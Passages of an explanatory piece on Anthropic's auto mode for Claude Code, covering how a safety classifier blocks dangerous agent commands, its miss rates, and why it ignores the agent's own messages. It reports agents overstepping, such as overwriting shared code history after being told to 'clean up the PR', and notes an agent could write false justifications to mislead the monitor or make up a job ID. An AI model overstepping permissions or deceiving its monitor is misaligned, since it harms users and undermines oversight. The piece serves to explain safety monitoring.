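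After a block, the agent is instructed to look for a safer way to do the task without asking the user. The harness prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The argument for this, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* puts it, is that asking for approval each time is safe but means users can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though those customers may have differed in other ways.

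The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier, like the agent, took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the instruction had not mentioned. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

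Auto mode also does little about wrong guesses that are merely unwanted. The classifier doesn't check the agent's edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them later. If an agent guesses the wrong audience for a summary or the wrong order for a list, nothing will stop it. The user will find out by reading the result, or sooner if the agent mentions the guess.

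The classifier never reads such a statement, because Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its input. An agent could otherwise write a persuasive but false justification, such as that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. When Anthropic tried including those messages along with the results of the agent's tools, the classifier became worse at catching oversteps. This only hints that an explanation can make a bad guess look better to a person, since the reader was a model and the test changed two things at once. Leaving the messages out also removes useful information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.
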